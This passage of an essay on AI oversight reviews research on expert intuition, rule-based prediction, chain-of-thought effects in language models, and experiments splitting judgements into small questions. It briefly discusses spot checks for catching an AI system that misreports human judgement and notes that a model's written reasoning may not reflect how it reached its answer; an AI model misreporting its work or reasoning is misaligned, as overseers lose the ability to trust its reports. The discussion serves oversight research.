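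This reply is partly right, but overseers can also repeat and test large judgements if the same sort of case keeps coming up, as the radiologist's record shows. Small questions have the clearest advantage when the large one arises only once. Nobody can build a record on whether one hospital should replace all its scanners next year, but the question of how often a certain model of scanner breaks down will come up in many other decisions.

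*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives some theoretical support for repetition. It calls a computation robust if changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers never changes the result. It proves that when a computation is robust, a person can check the work of a single AI system with no opposing debater. The paper suggests making tasks robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. The principle is the same as in a spot check, where 300 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a false answer if more than 1% of the answers in a long record are false.

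"False" here means that the AI system has reported something different from what people would say. A spot check can catch a system that misreports human judgement, but it can't catch errors in that judgement, because the check consists of asking the same people again. Robustness also offers little protection against shared errors. Suppose the X-rays come from a portable machine that makes every edge look soft. All the answers about borders may then be wrong in the same direction, and they make up a third of the answers, not 1%. A second, better machine would help, but rewording the question would not.

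So an overseer needs judges who make different mistakes, or something outside human judgement to check it against. There is some evidence that mixing people and AI systems helps with the first. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that groups of people and an AI model were about equally accurate on a set of safety questions, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but often got different questions right. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, but still a good deal of overlap.

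Debate may correct some mistaken judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), about half the judges began with a false general belief that bore on the question. People corrected their judgments during the debate, but weaker AI models did not. This is encouraging for errors that a debater can describe to the judge, but less so for errors of perception, such as a radiologist's failure to notice a faint shadow that neither debater can put into words.

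Outside standards are easiest to find in mathematics, where researchers can compare people's judgements with proofs. The safety case sketch warns that judges who do well in mathematics may not do well on other subjects. On those subjects, overseers can test for biases psychologists know about, but others may remain, and it is unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable.

Testing the small judgements also leaves the choice of questions and the weighing of answers untested. An overseer might find that people answer the questions about opacity, borders and location with 99% accuracy, yet the diagnosis could still be pneumonia for patients with collapsed lungs. To find the mistake, somebody would have to compare the diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have.

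## How far human experts' intuition can be stated, taught or beaten by rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, disagreed for decades about how experts judge a case at a glance. Dreyfus held that experts do not follow rules, while Simon thought they recognise patterns stored in memory. If Simon was right, a patient questioner might recover those patterns from an expert, or build up a similar store some other way. Dreyfus's view implies that an expert has no rules to give an overseer who asks for them.

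### Rules and stored patterns

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill in five stages, from novice to expert. Learner drivers change gear at the speed their instructor has named, and with experience they come to do it without thinking of any speed. As Tsai (2022) explains in *Beyond intuitive know-how*, the brothers thought that experts still deliberate at times, falling back on rules when a situation is unfamiliar and sometimes stopping to test an intuition they already have. When nothing unusual is happening, experts "do what normally works".

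The Dreyfus brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. A strong player can evidently play well without conscious calculation, but the experiment didn't measure how much better he would have played with it. Chabris and Hearst (2003) later found that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in fast games than in slow ones, so calculation adds something even at that level.

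Simon wrote in 1992 that intuition, the quick part of an expert's skill, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a situation provides a cue, the cue brings back something the expert has learned, and that supplies the answer.

Simon's best-known evidence also came from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces, a master placed about 16 correctly, a good club player about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three players placed only about three or four correctly. The master's advantage came from seeing familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, rather than from a better memory in general. Each group took up only one place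 in his memory.

The original experiment had only three participants, one at each skill level. Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments in 1996 and found that strong players remember even random boards slightly better than weaker players do, though their advantage is much larger on real positions. Remembering a position is also different from choosing a good move in it, so the original experiment is more direct evidence for Simon's account of what masters see than for his account of how they decide.

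Simon estimated that a chess master knows roughly 50,000 groups of pieces. If the master could describe one to an interviewer every ten minutes, the full list would take about four years of full-time work. In practice nobody could collect it this way, because the master isn't aware of which groups he has learned.

The Dreyfus brothers rejected the idea of a store. According to Tsai, they thought that practice changes the connections between neurons so that similar situations come to produce similar responses, and that the brain keeps no record of the separate cases. This also roughly describes how an artificial neural network learns. For an overseer, the two theories are more alike than they seem, because both imply that an expert can respond correctly to a pattern without being able to describe it, and neither rules out that someone else could find a description that works.

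### Getting rules out of experts

People who built expert systems had to state experts' knowledge as rules, which they found hard. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, thought collecting this knowledge was the bottleneck. In his account of a typical interview, the expert gives a rule, the programmer finds a case that breaks it, and the expert replies that with enough experience you see that the rule isn't always true. The knowledge may then turn into "ten thousand special cases". Dreyfus thought this happened because experts who have to state rules go back to the ones they learned as students, which they stopped using long ago.

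Some of the resulting programs were nevertheless good. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments proposed by MYCIN and by doctors for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing which were MYCIN's. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% of those from members of Stanford's medical faculty. The sample was small, and choosing a drug for an infection may suit rules better than most medical decisions do, but the rules clearly contained much of what the specialists knew.

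Rules can also be found without asking an expert to state them. Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They collected one by interviewing a plant pathologist, and a computer derived the other from about 300 plants whose diseases were known. On new plants, the computer's rules ranked the right disease first about 97% of the time, compared with about 72% for the expert's rules. People could read both sets. According to a story repeated in textbooks, the pathologist was so impressed that he adopted the computer's rules in place of his own. His knowledge of what to look at still contributed a great deal, because people had to describe each plant to the computer using a list of 35 features, such as the condition of the leaves and the time of year. He was worse at explaining how to combine those features into a diagnosis.

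Better questions can also help experts explain what they know. Nurses in neonatal intensive care sometimes sense that a premature baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) found that the nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew, but recalled many specific signs when asked to go through particular cases in detail. Some of these signs did not appear in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A memory of a past case can include signs that the nurse noticed only afterwards, so a list like this still needs testing on new babies. Still, the nurses could pass on knowledge that they had at first been unable to explain.

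### Chicks and a single instruction

Chick sexing is philosophers' favorite example. Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks on the day they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Experts turn the chick over, look at its cloaca (the rear opening), and decide. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) reports that these experts say that in many cases they have no idea how they do it. One expert quoted in *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, from The Last Word on Nothing, recalled a colleague saying "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

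Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested whether experts' intuition about the sex of chicks could be taught as a rule. Experts sex 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second, and people had thought the skill took years to learn. Biederman consulted a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks in fifty years, and worked out from photographs which part of the cloaca mattered. The resulting one-sentence instruction was to find a particular small bump and call the chick male if the bump is rounded and female if it is flat or hollow.

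People with no experience first judged 18 photographs and got 60.5% right, slightly better than guessing. After reading the instruction, they judged the same photographs in a different order and got 84% right. A group of professional sexers scored 72% on these pictures, which included many rare and difficult types. The correlation between the beginners' errors and the experts' across the pictures also rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which is good evidence that the beginners were now using much the same feature as the experts.

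The experiment did not turn beginners into professionals. A professional handles a live, struggling chick, has to find the bump before judging its shape, and can feel it as well as see it. At 98% accuracy, she makes about 20 mistakes in 1,000 chicks, while someone with 84% accuracy would make 160. The experiment also relied on somebody knowing which feature to point out. The experts who claimed not to know how they decided could not have written the instruction, so a vision researcher had to reduce the skill to judging whether a bump is round.

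Experts who can't say how they know something may just not have been asked the right question yet. Decomposition works best in such cases, because answering one small question is enough to reproduce most of the expert's skill. A beginner can answer that question, and another beginner can check the answer.

### A signal nobody can point to

Radiologists have an ability that nobody has yet reduced to explicit rules. Karla Evans and colleagues (2016) showed them mammograms, X-rays of the breast, for half a second each, and asked whether the woman should come back for further examination. The radiologists did better than chance, but when they also had to mark where the abnormality was, their marks were no better than guesses.

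Psychologists measure this kind of performance with d′ (d-prime), which is 0 for guessing and rises as people get better at telling two types of picture apart. The radiologists' d′ was about 1. At that level, someone with no bias towards either answer would be right about 69% of the time, which is far too low to diagnose anyone. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, such a radiologist would pick out three or four of them and also recall about 300 healthy women.

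Radiologists still beat chance when Evans and colleagues showed them only the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one, so they did not need to compare the two. Tissue density, an obvious candidate, did not seem to explain the result, and fine detail in the image mattered more than broad shapes. Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019) reported that radiologists could pick up some signal of cancer in mammograms taken three years before any visible sign of it. They suggest that radiologists learn some statistical property of the whole texture over thousands of images. Nobody has turned that property into an instruction like the one for sexing chicks.

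An overseer who divided the mammogram into squares and asked "Is there a lump here?" would lose this signal completely, because every honest answer for the healthy breast would be no. Asking a radiologist whether the tissue in each square looks abnormal might keep some of the signal, since tissue without a tumour still carries part of it. Dividing the image may therefore do less harm than asking about features that people can name instead of whether the tissue looks abnormal.

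Evans and colleagues could still measure how much these impressions were worth, because they knew which women had cancer.

### When a formula beats the expert

With outcomes like these, researchers can test whether the expert is better than a simple formula. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, raised the question in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). To predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, a clinician can read the file, talk to the prisoner and form an impression. A statistician can use a fixed rule to combine a few facts from the file, such as age and the number of earlier convictions. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and the clinicians clearly did better in at most one.

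William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such studies, mostly on medicine and psychology. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Experts and rules did about equally well in nearly half the studies, and the experts did substantially better in only eight. Experience made little difference. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, even though the interview gave them information that the formula lacked. The woman at the railway station, who had only a five-minute talk to go on, might well be right about her friend, but these studies are no reason for her to be confident.

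In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg found that formulas built to imitate clinical psychologists predicted patients' true diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did. He used the judgements of 29 psychologists, some still in training, who had decided from questionnaire scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula, which multiplies every score by a weight and adds the results. He chose the weights to reproduce that psychologist's answers, without using the true diagnoses.

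A rule copied from an expert's judgments can outdo the expert because it leaves out her inconsistency. Suppose a doctor judges how ill people are by adding two test results, but her mood moves each rating up one point, down one point or not at all, with equal chances. Ann's results add up to 7 and Ben's to 6, and Ann is in fact sicker. The doctor will rate Ann at 6, 7 or 8 and Ben at 5, 6 or 7. Of the nine equally likely pairs of ratings, Ann is ahead in six, Ben is ahead in one, and two are ties. If the doctor settles ties by tossing a coin, she ranks Ann first 78% of the time, while a rule that simply adds the test results always does.

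Now someone fits a formula to several hundred of the doctor's ratings. Her moods are unrelated to the test results, so their effects cancel out, leaving a formula that simply adds the two results. It puts Ann first every time. The formula does better than the doctor because it applies her own method without being affected by her moods.

The formula also leaves out anything she noticed that the test results don't show. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go tonight, but anybody who knew that he had just broken his leg would do better to ignore it. The formula is more accurate only if the judge's inconsistency causes more error than such extra knowledge prevents, as it usually did in the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed.

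Robyn Dawes took the argument further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) by comparing people, and the formulas that imitate them, with two cruder methods. One gave each fact a random weight, constrained only to count in the right direction. The other put all the facts on the same scale and weighted them equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with what happened, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

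| Prediction | People | Formula imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the imitations, and in Oregon much better, so Goldberg's formulas had not captured any fine sense of how much each score matters. The experts' contribution was knowing which facts to look at and whether each one was a good or bad sign. Dawes thought that people are much better at this than at combining the facts afterwards.

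In Hillel Einhorn's *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972), three pathologists looked at tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was nearly always fatal at the time. They rated nine features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the nine features did, to some extent.

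Decomposition worked well here, which counts against the translation argument. The pathologists answered small questions that needed a trained eye, a formula combined their answers, and the result was better than their own overall verdict. Anyone who writes a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an AI system's work, hopes for something similar. But the tasks in these studies are similar to one another. Their outcomes were hard for anybody to predict (the best correlation in the table is 0.60), a few facts carried most of the usable information, and the importance of one fact depended little on the others. Translation is different, because nobody could translate a French sentence by giving it nine ratings and adding them up.

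### Whether putting a judgement into words harms it

Formulas use the expert's description of a case but replace her judgement of it. An overseer may instead want her to explain her judgement, and there is some evidence that explaining a judgement changes it.

Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while the rest did something unrelated. When asked to pick the robber out of eight photographs, 38% of those who had described him succeeded, compared with 64% of the others. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this effect verbal overshadowing.

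In 2014 more than thirty laboratories repeated the experiment, following a plan they had published in advance. Alogna and colleagues reported that the effect was real but depended heavily on timing. People who described the robber straight after the video were only 4 percentage points less likely to pick him out. Those who waited twenty minutes before describing him were 16 points less likely. The robber was always among the photographs, so some of the drop may come from people being less willing to pick anybody rather than remembering his face less well.

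The harm also seems to depend on what people describe. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reviews research showing that describing does not hurt people's memory for things that are easy to describe, such as a spoken statement, or their ability to solve logical problems. An overseer could reduce the risk by asking a radiologist for her verdict first and her reasons afterwards.

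Liu and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. These models often do better when they write out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought. The team had models current in 2024 do six tasks on which thinking in words makes people perform worse, both with and without written reasoning.

One study tested language models on strings of letters generated by hidden rules. Each model saw 15 examples and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. People can learn to do this fairly well without being able to state the rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first, where guessing would give 50%. The study's largest drop, 36 points, was between GPT-4o and o1-preview, a different model that always reasons, so reasoning may not account for all of it. Most of the other models lost between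 2 and 9 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no real change.

Another task copied the robbery experiment. The model saw a face and had to find the same person among five photographs, all fitting the same description of age, hair, eye colour and so on. All six models did worse when they reasoned, though one of the drops could have been chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%.

A third task shows most clearly how reasoning can mislead. GPT-4o had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature gave the right group for eight of the ten, but each vehicle also had its own number plate, so the model could simply memorise the answers. It learned all ten in about three rounds when it answered directly, but needed more than twelve on average when it reasoned, and often never finished. It kept getting about eight right, as it would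 by relying on the single feature. The difference disappeared when Liu and colleagues firmly told it to match number plates. The model could therefore learn the task while reasoning, but without that instruction, reasoning drew it towards the kind of rule that is easy to state.

The other three tasks gave mixed results. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53% to 94% on one set of questions about spotting logical contradictions. It also helped most models choose the best of four flats from a long list of good and bad points, because they could keep the whole list in view and add up the points. The original finding that people choose better flats when distracted did not hold up in a large replication in 2015. Reasoning made no clear difference to how well models judged the water level in tilted glasses.

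Liu and colleagues picked tasks where they expected reasoning to hurt performance, so their results are weak evidence of how often it does so in general. To test whether the hints from psychology had been useful, they compared their 50 results with 378 from earlier research. In 100,000 random draws of 50 earlier results, the average drop was never as large as in their own.

Later work has found that the length of the reasoning also matters. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as models reason longer. Some of these findings are hard to interpret, because a model may reason longer on difficult questions that it would have got wrong anyway. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides better evidence. On questions about what other people believe or want, long reasoning was associated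 with wrong answers, and limiting its length improved the results.

Extra thinking can help or hurt models even on common-sense questions. In *BrainBench* (2026), it helped with questions about what somebody really meant, because models could drop an overly literal reading. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where models sometimes started with the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), summing up earlier studies, notes that a model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. Similarly, the man who defended his view of a productivity system by quoting research from Twitter may not have formed that view from the research.

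Models have improved greatly since 2024, and the best recent evidence comes from very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception questions than with questions about text and symbols.

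So the problem with today's models reasoning about pictures is more that it helps little than that it does harm. This is probably because reasoning works on what the model has already perceived. If the model has misread the colour of a letter in a neon sign, longer reasoning about the sign still starts from the wrong colour. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

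Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into 136 families of four similar ones, and a model passed a family only if it answered all four correctly on each of four attempts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right and passed 92.4% of families. If its mistakes were random, it would have got all sixteen answers right in only about 70% of families. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in a few kinds of question, and asking those questions again would not remove them.

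Faisal puts the human raters' average score on these questions at 90.8% for one attempt, which is below the best models' scores. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

Other tests suggest that some visual judgements remain easier for people than for models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 questions that people answer easily, though it does not try to establish the cause. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a question about whether the chains in a photograph of horses pulling ploughs are bearing the load. Three leading models answered on every attempt that the chains were slack. A person sees at once that they are taut and can say so, unlike the radiologist who has only half a second to look. An overseer who delegates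 small visual questions like this to AI assistants should check the answers by hand.

### When an intuition deserves trust

By the 2000s, psychologists had two bodies of evidence that seemed to conflict. Gary Klein studied fire commanders, nurses and other people who made good decisions quickly but could not explain them. Daniel Kahneman, who worked in Meehl's tradition, had spent much of his career studying judgements that felt right but were wrong. As a young officer in the Israeli army, he had watched candidates for officer training work through a group exercise and felt sure he could tell who would make a good leader. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were hardly better than guesses, yet he felt just as sure about the next group.

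The two men spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed, and published the result as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". They set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

(1) The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can pick up really do go with the outcomes.

(2) The expert must have had enough practice, with good enough feedback, to learn those cues.

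An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a great deal of luck, but the odds stay the same, so a player can learn them. A company's share price in five years probably fails the first condition, because any cues are weak and other investors have already acted on them. Kahneman and Klein regarded confidence as a poor guide in either case, because a person can feel equally sure with and without skill.

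The conditions account for most of the results above. A chess master has played thousands of games in which bad moves lose. Male and female day-old chicks differ in the same way every year, and a trainee can find out within seconds whether a more experienced sexer agrees. A person can also be skilled at one part of a job and only feel skilled at another. A clinical psychologist who predicts how a patient will be doing in five years seldom hears whether she was right, and the outcome depends on jobs, marriages and accidents that no questionnaire covers. But she may be very good at judging how a patient will react to her next remark, because she finds that out at once, many times a day.

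Radiologists fall in between. Cancer changes tissue in regular ways, so they meet the first condition. But a radiologist who misses a tumour on a mammogram may not find out for two years, or at all if the patient moves to another city. A hospital could provide faster feedback by mixing old mammograms with known outcomes into each day's work and giving the radiologist the answer straight away.

An overseer can check both conditions without following the expert's reasoning, because they concern the subject and the expert's training. This makes them useful for judgements that are hard to break into steps. Checking the feedback includes asking whether the expert caused the outcomes that seemed to confirm the predictions. In early twentieth-century New York, a doctor was famous for recognising typhoid fever in patients before they had clear symptoms. He made his predictions by feeling patients'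 tongues, and they kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

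## What is lost when judgements are split up or written as criteria

In the studies of expert intuition, chess masters, clinicians and radiologists nearly always judged whole cases. In 2018, researchers interested in AI oversight began dividing the work among people to test whether many small contributions would combine into a correct answer.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

In an experiment called Relay, which ran from September to November 2018, programmers took ten-minute turns working on a problem. Each handed over the code and a shared page of notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. The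 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

One player later recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read them. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. In the longest chain, 41 players worked for ten minutes each, nearly seven hours in total, and one wrong line of code survived to the end. Someone who spends seven hours on a program usually develops some feeling for where it might be wrong, but none of these players had long enough to do so.

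The result of four out of 40 may partly reflect limited effort, since the problems received only 72 minutes of work each on average and 15 of them never had more than five players. Nobody ran a proper comparison with programmers working alone. The players were also new to working this way, and they passed one document down a line, whereas HCH and iterated amplification use a tree of separate subquestions. Relay shows that people find it hard to improvise a good decomposition in ten minutes, but practised players might do much better.

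### Judging film reviews one step at a time

The research organisation Ought ran a more controlled experiment in 2020. One participant, the "expert", read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, with subclaims backed by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. The experts were experts only because they had read the review, so the experiment tested what happens when judges lack context, not what happens to skills that take years to learn.

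The judges never saw the review or the whole argument. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and said how likely the claim would be if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations. An argument passed only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The total includes judgements on shorter versions of the same arguments.

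Judges who saw only the main claims did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was 0.91, its recall (the share of true claims accepted) was 0.42, and its overall accuracy was 0.69.

Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. Under these settings, a step passed if even its most sceptical judges thought it at least about 23% likely. The choice mattered a great deal because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Using the median judgement and a 75% threshold instead gave an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. Arguments with only one level reached 0.65, too close to 0.69 to show that a second level helped.

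The low recall comes partly from the rule that every step must pass. The arguments had about four steps each. If judges accept a good step 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a good four-step argument passes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Later debate schemes avoid this by relying on arguments that still hold despite a few errors.

Other mistakes came from splitting up the text. One review called a film's activists "rich kids" and "brats", and someone who saw only those words could reasonably believe the claim that they were high-school students. The rest of the review made it clear that they were older, but only through remarks scattered over several paragraphs, so no short quotation could correct the impression.

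Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. In one case, the argument was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but nothing connected the two. The reviewer actually welcomed the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't show that the connection was missing, because the expert could only quote from the review.

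The clearest loss involved a paragraph about Ruth, a character in a film. Her job at a nursing home brings her up against an elderly racist, a smoky truck blocks her way, and a stranger in a bar gives away a twist in her novel. No single sentence gives much indication of how good the film is, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Ought expected larger trees to capture such effects but did not test this. The paragraph is only about 135 words long, so one judge could read all of it under high-bandwidth oversight, but not under low-bandwidth oversight.

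The experiment can't show how much is lost in general by splitting up judgements, because no group of judges read the whole review or the whole argument for comparison. Ought also examined 12 true claims that the method had rejected under one setting, and found that the experts' mistakes (weak claims or badly chosen evidence) had contributed to 8 of the rejections.

### Three models of what people prefer

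An overseer can also divide a judgement without dividing the text, by writing a list of criteria and having a judge score the whole text on each one. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of people's shared preferences such lists can capture.

The dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from mathematics, programming, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are choices that people had already made, not ratings collected for the study. In some cases a gatekeeper, such as a conference, had accepted or rejected a text. In others, experts had picked the best few from a large pool, or a crowd had voted. This gave 42 tasks in which a model had to predict the choice from the text.

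Spangher and colleagues compared three models, each with more to go on than the one before:

(1) The first uses only programs. A program can count how many failing tests a code change fixes, or estimate the shape of a story's plot from its paragraphs and verbs.

(2) The second model adds written criteria. A language model scores the text on statements such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds", and the second model learns from people's choices how much weight to give each score.

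(3) The full model is a language model that learns directly from the texts and people's choices. It can also use the criteria scores.

The articulability gap is the part of people's shared preferences that the full model predicts but the model with written criteria does not. Spangher and colleagues used several search methods to propose the criteria, such as showing a language model texts that people had and had not preferred and asking what distinguished them. They also drew on a collection of 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guides and the rules of online communities.

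They measured each model's accuracy by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose someone picks one story that readers liked and one that they didn't, both at random. The AUC is the chance that the model gives the liked story the higher score. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1, so only the part above 0.5 reflects anything the model knows. The articulated share is therefore

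(AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post short stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The model with written criteria predicted these votes with an AUC of 0.665, and the full model with 0.792. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the articulated share is 0.165/0.292, or 57%. Programs alone reached an AUC of 0.609, a share of 37%. These are shares of what the full model can predict, and that model still ranks about one pair of stories in five in the wrong order.

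| What people chose | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Votes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Mathematics answer the asker accepted | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Code changes a project accepted | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
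| Votes for programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Papers a conference accepted | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| How often others cited a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |

The gaps in mathematics and programming are notable because developers often treat these as fields where a program can check the answer. In mathematics, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept (AUC of at most 0.55), and criteria such as whether the argument was brief and clear predicted it better. The gap in mathematics is therefore not evidence against proof checkers, which only have to establish that a proof is correct.

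Academic papers had some of the largest gaps. Reviewers often work from written guidelines, but Spangher and colleagues suggest that small research communities set their real standards among themselves and that newcomers learn them by taking part.

The result for jokes was surprising, since people usually think humour is hard to explain. Two of the best criteria for jokes were misdirection and "shareability". Shareability is easy to name, but scoring it takes a good sense of what people pass on to their friends. The language model that scored the jokes had presumably picked up that sense from the enormous amount of text it was trained on. Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as articulable depends on who reads the criteria. The 85% for jokes therefore means that a reader who already understands a good deal about jokes can judge them fairly well with a list of things to look for,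 not that anyone has reduced humour to explicit steps.

Gaps between the full model and the criteria were usually larger for crowd votes than for expert panels' choices, and they tended to be larger when more people were involved in a decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but the support is weak because facts about who decides and how explain only about 15% of the differences between tasks. A small gap can also mean little when both predict poorly. On one magazine's yearly list of the best very short stories, the criteria did at least as well as the full model, but neither did much better than chance.

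### Other explanations for the gap

The criteria did worse, and finding more of them would probably have helped only slightly. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, but the improvement was levelling off, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that further searching would have raised it only to about 0.668. Rewording the criteria to suit the model that scored them helped by at most 0.05, and using a better scoring model helped by at most about 0.03. More complicated ways of combining the scores made almost no difference, just as simple weighted sums were hard to beat in the studies of clinicians.

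The full model might also have an unfair advantage, because it started from a language model trained on much of the web up to December 2023 and could have recognised popular stories. Five tasks had enough texts from both before and after that date to check this, and the gap was no larger for the older texts.

Changing fashions explain part of the gap on some tasks. Spangher and colleagues retrained the full model on only older texts and tested it on newer ones. For jokes, the gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.007, so nearly all of the full model's advantage depended on having seen recent examples. For accepted conference papers, the gap hardly changed (0.156 and 0.144).

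The 57% for stories needs more caution than the other figures. Stories posted early get more votes, and posting time alone predicts the votes with an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model's. The full model is not given the posting time, but the text could carry some information about it if, for example, stories written in a hurry read differently. A statistical correction for timing cut the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. Comparing only stories posted at a similar point in the queue shrank it by about 30%. Timing therefore probably accounts for some of what the criteria seem not to capture.

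Another test on the same stories helps show whether the missing part can be put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how many votes the story had received. Spangher and colleagues then trained a model on the descriptions alone. Its AUC was 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories and 0.665 for the criteria. So the descriptions kept 77% of the advantage that full texts have over criteria. In a smaller test, removing all praise and blame from the descriptions made almost no difference.

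Most of what the criteria missed would thus fit into sixty words about each story. What no one managed to write down was how to get from such a description to a prediction of what readers would like, which the model had to learn from tens of thousands of examples. An overseer who received only the descriptions would need similar experience to use them. (The model that wrote the descriptions also had to decide what was worth mentioning, which takes some judgement of its own.)

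Spangher and colleagues also tried to identify directly what the criteria missed, by studying texts that the full model had judged correctly and the criteria had not. Readers noticed that these texts were often unusually clear, had a twist at the end or did something new. The researchers turned 89 such observations into measurements and added them to the criteria. This narrowed the gap with the full model on only 6 of 15 tasks, and never by more than 0.025.

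One of these measurements was whether regular readers would find a joke cheap or overused, and the model that scored it answered yes for 99% of jokes. A judge who sees one joke at a time has nothing to compare it with. People who have read the forum for years recognize a repeated joke at once, but a decomposition that gives each judge a single item removes that knowledge, even if the item is complete.

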